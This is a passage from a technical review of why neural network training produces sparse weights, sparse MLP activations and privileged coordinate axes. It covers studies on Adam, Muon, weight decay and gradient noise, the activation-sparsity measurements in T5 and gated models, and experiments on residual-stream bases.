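A test that doesn't involve circuits also favors the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single MLP weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers checked the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for only 15 percent and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for even fewer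 in two dense ones, 1.5 percent and 0.4 percent. The dense models had very few weights with a large individual effect, so they may do similar things with many small weights that are hard to describe one at a time.

To test whether dense models contain the same structure in a less visible form, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A second test of this kind worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

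*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to sparsify the attention connections of a trained model. For two tasks in GPT-2, the most important attention heads before this training overlapped by only about 40 to 50 percent with those after it. Imposing sparsity therefore seems to reorganize a model's computation as well as make it easier to see.

A network with dense weights can still have sparse activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as those sparse autoencoders find.

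### How large-model training differs from the theorems

Most of the theorems also assume a kind of training that differs from the way companies train large models.

| Common assumption | Usual practice | Does the bias survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit to the data | Text that no model can predict exactly | In diagonal networks, during training |
| Weights start near zero | Standard random initialization | More weakly, unless noise restores it |
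| Gradient flow | Finite steps of AdamW or Muon | Finite steps preserve it, but Adam changes it |
| No weight decay | Weight decay | Plain decay strengthens it, but AdamW may not |
| Many passes over fixed data | About one pass | Unclear |

**Exact fit.** The same words can continue in different ways, so a language model can't reach zero loss on its training text. If a phrase continues with one word 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.61, which the model reaches when its scores for the two words differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The margin theorems require such differences to grow without limit. Berthier's result on the lasso is more relevant, because it describes diagonal networks before they have fitted the data, when their time-averaged coefficients are sparser.

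**Initialization.** Standard initial weights were close to the kernel regime in experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, so the bias toward sparse coefficients should be weak. Noise might restore it. Li and colleagues' theorem on Adam with noisy targets allows initial weights of any size, as long as they are close enough to the set of weights that fit the data exactly. However, it assumes that the model can fit the data exactly.

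It also requires Adam to average squared gradients over a number of steps that grows like 1/η², where η is the step size. For η = 0.001, this is on the order of a million steps. Gao and colleagues averaged over about 20. The requirement may be stricter than necessary, since Li and colleagues saw the predicted behavior in matrix factorization while averaging over about 1,000 steps.

Small finite steps and random batches barely change the bias of diagonal networks, though Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's proof assumes that all layers start at identical values and that an exact solution exists.

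Replacing gradient descent with Adam can make a much larger difference. When gradients change slowly, Adam divides each weight's gradient by roughly its own size, so all weights move at about the same speed. This removes the proportional growth that produces the L1 bias. In the example with x = (1, 2) and target 2, a two-factor diagonal network that starts near zero would increase both coefficients equally and first fit the data at (0.67, 0.67), while gradient flow from the same start ends close to (0, 1). Li and colleagues proved that Adam has a bias toward zeros, but it appears only once the loss is low.

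Muon, a newer optimizer, makes the singular values of each matrix update roughly equal. By the same reasoning, it should reduce the advantage of large singular values that leads to low rank in matrix factorization, but none of the theorems above covers Muon. Li and colleagues include a related optimizer, Shampoo, in their analysis but give no explicit formula for the quantity it minimizes.

**Weight decay.** With plain gradient descent, weight decay on two factors is an L1 penalty on their product. Li and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover the separate weight-decay step of AdamW, and a rough calculation suggests that it matters. Take coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ and weight decay of strength λ. Let gᵢ be the average gradient of the loss with respect to βᵢ, and let Gᵢ be the root mean square of this gradient over batches. The gradient for uᵢ is vᵢ times as large, but Adam's division cancels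 the size of vᵢ, so Adam pushes uᵢ with strength |gᵢ|/Gᵢ. The decay pulls it back with strength λ|uᵢ|. The same holds for vᵢ, so the two effects balance when both factors have size √|βᵢ| and

|gᵢ| = λGᵢ√|βᵢ|.

With plain gradient descent the balance is |gᵢ| = λ, so a coefficient goes to zero if the magnitude of its loss gradient stays below λ. With AdamW, the gradient needed to maintain a coefficient shrinks as the coefficient does, so small coefficients can remain nonzero. This calculation ignores the random motion of the weights and the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its update.

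Bartolomaeus and Rauhut assume that training repeatedly draws batches from a fixed dataset, whereas a large language model sees most of its text about once. In plain linear regression, training is biased toward a small L2 norm only because the weights stay in the span of the inputs. Once the inputs span the whole space, as they can after a long run on new data, this restriction disappears and the data alone determine the best weights. Diagonal networks then have the same unique best coefficients, and the implicit bias affects only how quickly each coefficient approaches its final value. In a nonlinear network, many settings of the weights can still compute the same function, so the optimizer may still be biased toward some of them even with unlimited data.

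## Activation sparsity in transformer MLP layers

Ordinary training of transformers with ReLU units leaves those units inactive on most inputs, though none of the theorems so far predicts this. Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues reported the pattern in 2021, and *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of it.

They studied MLP layers with ReLU units, which compute

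MLP(x) = Σᵢ [kᵢ·x]₊ vᵢ,

where x is the token's vector and kᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i. The unit is active on x if kᵢ·x is positive. If kᵢ·x is zero or negative, the unit contributes exactly nothing to the output for that token.

### How few units are active

T5-Base, a language model, has 3,072 units in each MLP layer. At initialization, about half are active on a typical token, because random weights make kᵢ·x positive as often as negative. After training, an average of 2.7 percent were active, or about 83 units, and individual layers ranged from 1.1 to 12 percent. The average was 6.3 percent in ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. ViT normally uses a smoother activation function called GELU. Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

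The average activation rate in a trained T5-Base is low because most units are active on few tokens, not because a few units are always active and the rest are dead. When the researchers ran about 410,000 tokens through the first layer, 93.5 percent of the units were active on fewer than 10 percent of the tokens, while a few were active on about half. No unit was dead, though the least active one was active on only about four tokens. The other layers looked similar.

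The share of active units was almost the same on training text and new text. It was usually higher in the first and last few layers than in the middle. Wider MLP layers had a smaller share of active units but a larger number of them. Deeper models also tended to be sparser. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had less than 1 percent of their units active, while no layer in the shallower models was that sparse.

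### Controls with random data

The sparsity might simply reflect the structure of natural data. Li and colleagues tested this by training vision transformers on data without that structure.

| Training data | Active share compared with natural images and labels | Active share in the densest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, random labels | Lower in early layers, higher in later ones | Under 10% |
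| Images of random pixels | Lower in the first four layers, higher in the last few | Under 10% |
| Endless new random images with random labels | Lower in the first four layers, much higher in the middle | About 10 to 20% |

In the last experiment, the network never saw the same image twice, so it could not memorize the labels. There was also no pattern to learn, since the best prediction was the same for every image. Still, far fewer units were active than the 50 percent active at initialization.

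Sparse activation alone is not evidence that a network has learned meaningful features. If 5 percent of a trained model's units are active, the relevant comparison is a similar model trained on noise, where the share may be nearly as low. Comparing it with an untrained model shows only that training had some effect.

Data still influenced sparsity in these controls. Replacing 50 or 70 percent of the labels with random ones lowered the share of active units, and the middle layers were denser on endless noise than on natural images. The active units in T5 may be meaningful, but showing this requires other evidence, such as what individual units respond to.

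### The gradient at initialization

Because none of the controls removed the sparsity, Li and colleagues suspected that it came from the training process. At initialization, each active unit adds a random vector to the output, which tends to increase the error. Suppose the target is 3 and the only active unit has activation 2 and an outgoing weight of either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The output is then 2 or −2, and half the squared error is 0.5 or 12.5, which averages 6.5. With an activation of 1, the average would be 5. Reducing the activation therefore lowers the error on average, although it raises the error when the outgoing weight is 1.

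The general argument is similar. Let pᵢ = kᵢ·x be the input to an active unit, f(x) the network's output and y the target. The derivative of half the squared error with respect to pᵢ is

vᵢ·(f(x) − y) = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + (terms from the other active units) − vᵢ·y.

If the outgoing weights are random, uncorrelated and zero on average, the last two parts average to zero. The first part is positive, so the expected derivative is positive and a gradient step tends to lower pᵢ. Li and colleagues proved that the expected derivative is also positive for the cross-entropy loss, which language models use.

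The proof covers only the last ReLU layer of a network at the first training step. After that step, the outgoing weights depend on the targets, so the activation of a unit that reduces the error may grow. In T5, the share of active units kept falling well beyond the first step before it leveled off.

The argument also doesn't fully explain exact zeros. Under the squared loss, the expected push on pᵢ weakens as pᵢ approaches zero, so it would shrink the activation without making it zero. But a unit uses the same incoming weights for every input, so a gradient step that lowers its response to one token can also lower its responses to similar tokens, and some of those responses may then fall below zero.

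### Large steps and gradient noise

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, proposed an explanation that covers more of training. When the step size is large, stochastic gradient descent bounces between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the training loss stays roughly constant until the step size decreases. They argue that the weights drift toward sparser solutions during this plateau.

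The drift comes from the random choice of training examples. With the squared loss, a step on one random example is equivalent to a step on all the examples with random errors added to the targets. The variance of these errors is proportional to the loss, so the noise stays strong while the loss is high.

In a diagonal linear network, the noise changes each weight in proportion to its size, which tends to shrink weights. For example, if the noise multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the expected size stays the same, but one change of each kind leaves the weight at 0.75 of its original size. Over many steps, most weights subject only to this noise shrink toward zero, while the gradient maintains those needed to fit the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a proof by Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2022) that a similar process finds the sparsest solution in diagonal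 networks, under assumptions that make this solution recoverable.

For other networks, they conjecture that the noise reduces how strongly the outputs on the training examples depend on each weight. A ReLU unit's incoming weights affect the output only on inputs where the unit is active, so this dependence falls if the unit is active on fewer examples. If the conjecture is right, using larger steps for longer should produce sparser activations.

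To test this, the researchers trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on three image datasets without weight decay. They measured the share of distinct nonzero activations, counting strongly correlated units as one. Near the end of the network, this share was typically 50 to 60 percent with small steps and 10 to 20 percent with large ones. With large steps, test error on one dataset, CIFAR-100, also fell from about 60 to 35 percent, although the researchers don't claim that sparsity caused the improvement.

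In a comparison on diagonal networks, gradient descent with large steps but no sampling noise did not generally reach the sparsest solution, and neither did stochastic gradient descent with small steps.

The DenseNet figures are not directly comparable with the 2.7 percent in T5, because the DenseNet measure also falls when units become duplicates of one another, so a layer could score low even with all its units active. In a smaller test, where a network with 100 ReLU units fitted 12 data points, the simplification came from zero activations and did not require zero weights.

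The explanation is consistent with sparsity on endless random data, where the loss can't fall to zero, so the noise persists. Language models also can't reach zero loss, so the noise persists in their training too. But the experiments used convolutional and small fully connected networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, whereas language models are transformers usually trained with Adam or a related optimizer.

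### Flat minima and robustness

Gradient noise also favors flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) argue that this bias leads to sparse activations.

A small change to an MLP layer's incoming weights or to a token's vector slightly changes the input to each unit. An active ReLU unit passes this change on, but an inactive one blocks it because the ReLU has zero derivative for negative inputs. Having more inactive units can therefore make the loss less sensitive to both kinds of change.

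Peng and colleagues argue against two other ways a network might become less sensitive. It could shrink its weights, but they point to earlier findings that weights grow during training. It could also keep its gradients away from the directions the weights amplify most, but they found that the relevant matrices in ViT and T5 amplify most directions by broadly similar amounts, so few directions would let gradients avoid amplification. Their theorem for transformers assumes that training adds random perturbations, as dropout does by randomly switching off units.

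This explanation predicts zero derivatives, whereas the argument from initialization predicts small activations. Experiments on ReLU networks can't distinguish the two, because a ReLU unit's derivative and activation become zero together. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by using activation functions with a flat section at a height of 1.6 or −1.6. A unit whose input lies in this section has a zero derivative but a nonzero activation.

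They trained ViT-B/16 with these functions on small images. In most MLP layers, at least 70 percent of the derivatives became zero while at least 70 percent of the activations were nonzero. The units had moved to the flat section and away from zero activation, as the flat-minimum explanation predicts. However, they chose activation functions that amplify the effect and added extra bias terms to strengthen it.

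The same paper gives an exact equation for activation sparsity. The gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's incoming weights is gⱼx if the unit is active and zero otherwise, where gⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's activation. The squared length of the gradient for all incoming weights is therefore the sum of gⱼ²‖x‖² over the active units. Averaging over the training examples and rearranging gives

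average number of active units = (average squared gradient) / (average of gⱼ²‖x‖² over active units).

If the average squared gradient is 600 and each active unit contributes an average of 2, then an average of 300 units are active. With the cross-entropy loss, the numerator equals a measure of curvature that Peng and colleagues call augmented flatness. Lower values mean a flatter loss. Because the tokens in a transformer share weights, the equation for transformers treats each token as having its own copy of them.

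This equation holds for any ReLU network, sparse or dense, because it only divides a total by the average contribution of each active unit. It explains sparsity only if there is a separate reason for the ratio to fall. Peng and colleagues found that the numerator rose during training in ViT-B/16, but the denominator rose faster. By this measure, the loss became less flat while the activations became sparser, which makes it doubtful that flatness is the main cause. Late in training on a larger image dataset, the activations became denser again.

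Three changes meant to lower the ratio made activations sparser, by at least 36 percent in relative terms on new data. One of the changes was a new activation function, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

Li and colleagues found that sparse activations can make a network more robust. When they kept only the 128 largest activations in each MLP layer of a vision transformer, accuracy on images with random noise rose from 39.5 to 42.3 percent, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 74.8 percent. This doesn't mean that ordinary training makes activations sparse because sparsity improves robustness.

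### Models without ReLU

Most current language models use gated MLP layers instead of ReLU layers. A gated layer computes

W_d(u ⊙ g), with u = W_u x and g = σ(W_g x),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and σ is usually the SiLU, σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or GELU. These functions are close to zero for very negative inputs but almost never exactly zero. Counting the nonzero entries of the intermediate vector u ⊙ g would therefore give nearly 100 percent for every token.

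Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead measured how many entries a model does not need. Their top-p rule keeps the largest entries until their absolute values add up to a share p of the vector's L1 norm, and sets the rest to zero. For the vector (5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and p = 0.8, the rule keeps 5 and 3 and removes the other three entries (60 percent). If all five entries were equal, it would remove only one.

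They applied the rule to every layer and lowered p until accuracy dropped. The critical sparsity is the largest share of entries they could remove while the model kept at least 99 percent of its original accuracy. The table gives averages over nine tasks. The last column is for the MLP layer's input vector x, and the other two are for the intermediate vector.

| Model | Intermediate, pretrained | Intermediate, instruction-tuned | Layer input, pretrained |
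|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 59% | 63% | 35% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 69% | 79% | 43% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 74% | 84% | 51% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | 44% | 45% | 28% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3B | 50% | 58% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8B | 52% | 62% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 47% | 44% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 50% | 53% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 71% | 60% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 61% | 60% | 48% |
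| Qwen2.5, 14B | 72% | 69% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 66% | 69% | 54% |

Larger models generally tolerate the removal of more activations, though the trend is irregular in Qwen2.5. The critical sparsity also varies considerably between tasks. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since a rule designed for each layer might remove more activations.

These models are much less sparse than T5. At its critical sparsity, the pretrained Gemma 3 27B uses about 5,600 of the 21,504 entries in each intermediate vector, but the layer's output has only 5,376 dimensions. Because 5,376 independent directions are enough to produce any output, a combination of 5,600 is not sparse in the sense the dictionary hypothesis requires. T5-Base, by contrast, uses about 83 active units for an output with 768 dimensions.

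Removing many entries can have little effect even when most of them are active. If the entries of a vector follow a normal distribution around zero, the half with the smallest magnitudes account for only about 7 percent of its squared length. This may be why the layer input, which doesn't come directly from an activation function, also tolerates the loss of many entries.

*Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the smallest 70 percent of the intermediate entries raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 3 percent in most of the models tested. In a layer of Qwen3-8B, the entries roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero than the normal distribution. The smallest 70 percent of entries account for about 12 percent of the vector's squared length under a Laplace distribution and 22 percent under a normal one. So intermediate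 vectors have more small entries than a normal distribution would give, but no clear gap separates active from inactive units.

Szatkowski and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the activations in Gemma and LLaMA models, using a matrix with one row per token. The effective rank fell relative to the number of dimensions as the models grew, which suggests that activations in larger models are more redundant. But the gate vector g had about the same relative effective rank as the intermediate vector, although less of it could be removed without hurting performance. As before, a low effective rank is weak evidence about how many units each token uses.

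The trend with size could also be partly an artifact of batch size. The effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch, so with small batches, dividing it by a larger dimension would lower the result even if nothing else changed.

### Exact zeros and negligible entries

An activation of exactly zero has no effect on the output for that input, whereas a negligible activation has an effect that researchers choose to tolerate. The number of negligible activations therefore depends on the test and how much loss researchers permit. A small activation might matter on rare inputs that a benchmark doesn't include, so removing it could do harm even if average accuracy barely changes.

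In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) compared sparsity measured by exact zeros with sparsity measured by negligible contributions in the same models. For the second measure, they removed the units that contributed least to each layer's output until perplexity had risen by 1 percent. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the share of units still active was 61 percent lower than the share with nonzero activations, so more than half of the nonzero activations were negligible by this standard.

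They then trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using gated layers with either ReLU or SiLU, and tracked the share of non-negligible units. As the models trained on more data, this share fell with ReLU and rose with SiLU, approaching a limit in both cases. ReLU models were always sparser than SiLU models of the same size, although they performed about equally well on the test tasks. A larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters and nearly 800 billion training tokens, reached a sparsity of 93.5 percent.

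The limit hardly depended on model size at similar width-to-depth ratios, but smaller models approached it faster. Models that were deeper relative to their width were sparser, up to a point. This complicates the finding by Szatkowski and colleagues that larger models tolerate more removal, because the models they compared also differ in shape and training.

Recent models with squared ReLU units, which square the positive values, still produce many exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of zeros rose from about 50 to 82 percent during training in a model with 162 million parameters.

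In Nemotron-H-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, an average of 92.7 percent of the activations were exactly zero. Gated SiLU layers have exact zeros only if designers impose them. *SGA-Sparse* (2026), for example, multiplies the intermediate vector by a mask of zeros and ones, so its sparsity comes from the design rather than from an implicit bias.

The opposite trends in ReLU and SiLU models also limit how far the explanations above apply to current language models. Those explanations were developed for ReLU networks, where an inactive unit has both zero activation and zero derivative over a wide range of inputs. The SiLU has no such range, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments, longer training made SiLU models less sparse.

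## Whether training favors the neuron basis

The zeros in a ReLU layer are zeros in its neuron basis, which has one coordinate axis per unit. Under the dictionary hypothesis, features can point in any direction, so a feature corresponds to a single unit only if it lies along one of these axes. Whether training favors these axes depends on the part of the network and the optimizer.

### The L1 bias in rotated axes

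For the data point x = (1, 2) with target 2, a diagonal linear network with tiny initial weights converges to (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first points along (1, 1) and the second along (−1, 1), changes the data point's coordinates to (2.12, 0.71). The first coordinate now produces more output per unit of weight, so the solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0.94, 0) in the new axes.

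In the old axes, this solution is (0.67, 0.67). It fits the data, since 0.67 + 2 × 0.67 is 2 up to rounding, but it has no zeros. The old sparse solution (0, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71) in the new axes. Its L1 norm there is 1.41, while the new solution's is 0.94. A diagonal network therefore learns a different function if we rotate its inputs first.

The table gives the solutions that three procedures reach, all written in the old axes.

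| Procedure | Trained in the old axes | Trained in the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear regression, gradient descent from zero | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Diagonal network, tiny initial weights | (0, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Plain linear regression, equal steps for every weight | (0.67, 0.67) | (0, 1) |

The last procedure is a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount at each step. Its result also depends on the choice of axes, but it makes the two weights equal whichever axes it uses. An optimizer's result can therefore depend on the coordinate axes without the optimizer favoring solutions that are sparse along them.

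### Why a fully connected layer has no preferred input axes

The L1 bias of a diagonal network comes partly from its wiring, which gives each input coordinate its own hidden unit. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every coordinate. If the first layer is fully connected with weight matrix W, the rest of the network receives only Wx, where x is the input.

Suppose we rotate all the inputs, replacing x with Rx, and start training with first-layer weights WRᵀ instead of W. Since (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx, the rest of the network receives the same input. The gradient for W is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to Wx. With rotated inputs, each term becomes δxᵀRᵀ, so the gradient rotates in the same way as the weights. After every gradient descent step, the first-layer weights in the second run therefore equal those in the first run times Rᵀ, and the two networks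 make the same predictions on corresponding inputs.

If the initial weights W are independent draws from one normal distribution centered on zero, then for any rotation R of the input, WRᵀ is as likely a starting point as W. Training therefore treats all rotations of the input alike, and can't prefer functions that are sparse in the original input axes over functions that are equally sparse in rotated axes. Ordinary weight decay doesn't change this, since rotation preserves the L2 norm. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove that rotating the whole parameter space rotates the path of stochastic gradient descent in the same way, and note that this also holds with momentum.

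This symmetry can make a sparse function impossible to learn from a dataset that is large enough for a diagonal network. Take the four inputs

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1),

and let the target be the second coordinate. After training on the first three inputs, the solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1, 0, 0), which correctly predicts −1 for the fourth. Gradient descent on plain linear regression ends at (0.25, 0.75, −0.25, 0.25), which predicts 0.

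A nonlinear network with a fully connected first layer does no better on average. The inputs are at right angles to one another, so a reflection can reverse the fourth input and leave the other three unchanged. The argument above also applies to reflections, so the trained network's predictions for the fourth input and its negative have the same distribution, although the correct answers are −1 and 1.

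Ng made the symmetry argument in 2004. He showed that if a method treats all rotations alike, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, whereas with L1 regularization it grows only logarithmically. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) used the symmetry to compare fully connected networks with convolutional ones. Warmuth and colleagues compared fully connected networks with diagonal ones, using data much like those in the example.

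The argument doesn't rule out a preference for directions that the data determine. In the infinitely wide networks that Chizat and Bach studied, neurons turn toward the few input directions that separate the classes. If we rotated the data, those directions and the neurons would rotate with it.

### Nonlinearities and normalization

A function that acts on each unit separately breaks the rotational symmetry. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, with length 1.41. Rotation preserves length, so no later rotation can make these two outputs equal. The axes of a ReLU layer therefore affect what it computes.

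Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether later layers can compensate for a rotation. They took a convolutional network with 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR10, applied a random rotation just before a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. In a linear network, the next layer could undo the rotation. In the convolutional network, accuracy dropped substantially and retraining did not restore it. When they rotated and froze several layers in turn, the error rose about as much as if those layers had kept random weights.

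A rotated layer still has weights that training could have produced, so the drop indicates that training had fitted the weights to the axes. But the fit varies between training runs. Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different initial weights, using the best possible matching of their neurons. The matched neurons were only weakly correlated, and widening the networks didn't strengthen the correlation. In all but the narrowest networks, the neurons of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones. The match improved considerably when both networks had the same frozen early layers, so the earlier layers may partly determine the later layers' axes.

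No nonlinearity acts on individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream. Layers read from it and write to it through full matrices, so we could rotate everything the layers write, reverse the rotation wherever they read, and get the same function. The main exception is LayerNorm, a normalization step that subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each one by its own trained factor. Apart from this step, nothing in the architecture favors individual coordinates of the residual stream.

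### Adam and the residual stream

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates per token. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took values far larger than the rest.

One test of whether training favors the neuron basis used the kurtosis of each activation vector, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the others. If features pointed in random directions, the entries would roughly follow a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

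High kurtosis indicates that some axes are special, but a single axis can produce it. For example, if 1,279 entries follow a standard normal distribution and the last entry is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. Kurtosis also doesn't show what the large coordinates represent.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- They replaced LayerNorm with a version that works the same way in any rotated axes. The kurtosis stayed high.
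- They rotated the finished model's weights, in case rounding errors made some axes better than others. The loss barely changed.
- They trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all the layers. The kurtosis was about 3 in the residual stream but still high in the axes that the layers used for their computations.
- They trained another model with a different rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes. The kurtosis was about 3 in the residual stream and only slightly higher in the layers' own axes.

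Both models with built-in rotations reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one. Transformers therefore don't need special residual axes to work well, and the axes seem to be a side effect of training. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed them to Adam, because its separate step sizes for each weight depend on the axes in which the weights are stored.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD, it stayed near zero throughout, even though they trained for about 16 times as many steps to match the loss. This is strong evidence that Adam caused the outlier coordinates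 in this model, but they tested only one small model. They don't know how Adam does this, and they have only early evidence that learned features align with the outlier coordinates.

Maes and colleagues tested how much Adam benefits from the usual axes. They computed the gradients normally, rotated them, used Adam to compute an update in the rotated space, and rotated that update back. A random rotation of all the parameters slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16 percent and that of a vision transformer by 96 percent, but made little difference to a convolutional network.

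Rotations that mixed only the incoming weights of each unit did not significantly harm Adam's performance, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Adam therefore seems to depend little on the axes of a layer's input, although rotations that mix the weights of different units do slow it down. Rotating each layer to match the singular vectors of its gradient worked better than using the standard axes. These experiments measured training speed, so they don't show whether the resulting features lie along the axes.

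Caples and Neuhaus didn't test Muon, which changes the singular values of a gradient matrix but keeps its singular vectors. If we rotate a layer's inputs and outputs, the singular vectors rotate with them, and so does Muon's update. For weight matrices, Muon therefore has the same symmetry as gradient descent, which suggests that it should not create special residual axes. In practice, however, developers who use Muon usually still train the normalization factors and token embeddings with Adam, and the embeddings write directly to the residual stream.

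### Native and rotated axes in language models

Outlier coordinates could be large without having any particular meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual residual coordinates match anything outside the model better than random directions do. They used 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

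The researchers compared pairs of models by running both models on the same 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they used part of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation between those two coordinates on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's axes, which preserves all distances between sentences. If the original (native) axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the average held-out correlation.

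The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference was small but positive in all 12 pairs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027. The rotated score is well above zero because, among hundreds of directions, one usually correlates somewhat with the target. Two models that differed only in their random seed had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs.

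Native axes also did better at matching brain scans of people reading the sentences, and at matching linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. The table gives the average correlation with brain responses in two experiments, using all the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in the language regions.

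| Axes | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Native | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Best rotation found | 0.057 | 0.067 |

The native axes were about a third of the way from random to best in both experiments. They fell much further short of the best rotation in the comparisons with other models and with linguistic properties. For five types of linguistic property, a single rotation raised the average correlations on held-out examples to between 0.58 and 0.78, so most of this information lies along directions other than the coordinate axes. This is compatible with a dictionary whose features point in arbitrary directions, but the researchers chose the properties in advance and fitted the rotation to them.

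They also trained linear classifiers and regressions to predict the properties from the activations. In every model, the predictors' weights were more concentrated on a few units in the native axes than in random rotations. This again shows sparsity in the weights rather than in the activations.

The preference for native axes develops mostly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models, whose checkpoints are public, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The gap between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. It grew most after about 60 billion tokens.

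They suggest that Adam might be responsible. Adam also scales updates to the weights that connect MLP units to the residual stream. If a residual coordinate received most of its input from a few MLP units, it could inherit their preferences. They have not tested this, and none of the 12 models has a counterpart trained with gradient descent.

### Whether the findings conflict

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) appears to report the opposite. Oskin trained 125-million-parameter transformers that differed only in their random seed. Their middle layers represent concepts in directions that have little direct effect on the predicted next word, and Oskin calls the orientation of these directions a frame. To compare two models, Oskin first rotated one so that the directions used to read out predictions matched as closely as possible. The models' concept frames were still 89.7 degrees apart on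 average, compared with 91.4 degrees for a random orientation. Repeated measurements within one model differed by only about 20 degrees.

Oskin also showed that the choice of basis has little effect on performance. An extra loss term pushed the middle layers' activations to be uncorrelated along the axes of a randomly chosen basis. Seven of eight models trained successfully and largely adopted the basis. Their scores on two language benchmarks stayed in the normal range, and their perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

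These results are compatible with those of de Varda and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Oskin's initial rotation replaces one model's native axes, so the comparison can't show whether those axes were special. De Varda and colleagues keep the native axes and look for the best match for each axis separately. The advantage they find is so small that it would hardly affect the angle between whole frames. Oskin and Elhage and colleagues both found that a model can work equally well in many bases, but Adam can still make some of those bases more likely.

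The native axes seem to matter more in networks for vision and hearing. According to de Varda and colleagues, who use the same matching method, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, conference poster 2025, full article 2026) reports that the native axes of these networks and of sensory brain regions match across systems better than rotated axes do. These native axes also come much closer to the best possible match than those of language models.

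De Varda and colleagues suspect that language requires the same units to represent many kinds of information at once. The difference might also come from where the researchers measured. Convolutional networks usually apply a ReLU to each unit, but language models apply no such function to the residual stream. A fairer comparison would use the MLP units of language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues studied those units and found that circuits are sparse in the neuron basis, which suggests that the axes of MLP units matter more than those of the residual stream.

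### Incidental polysemanticity

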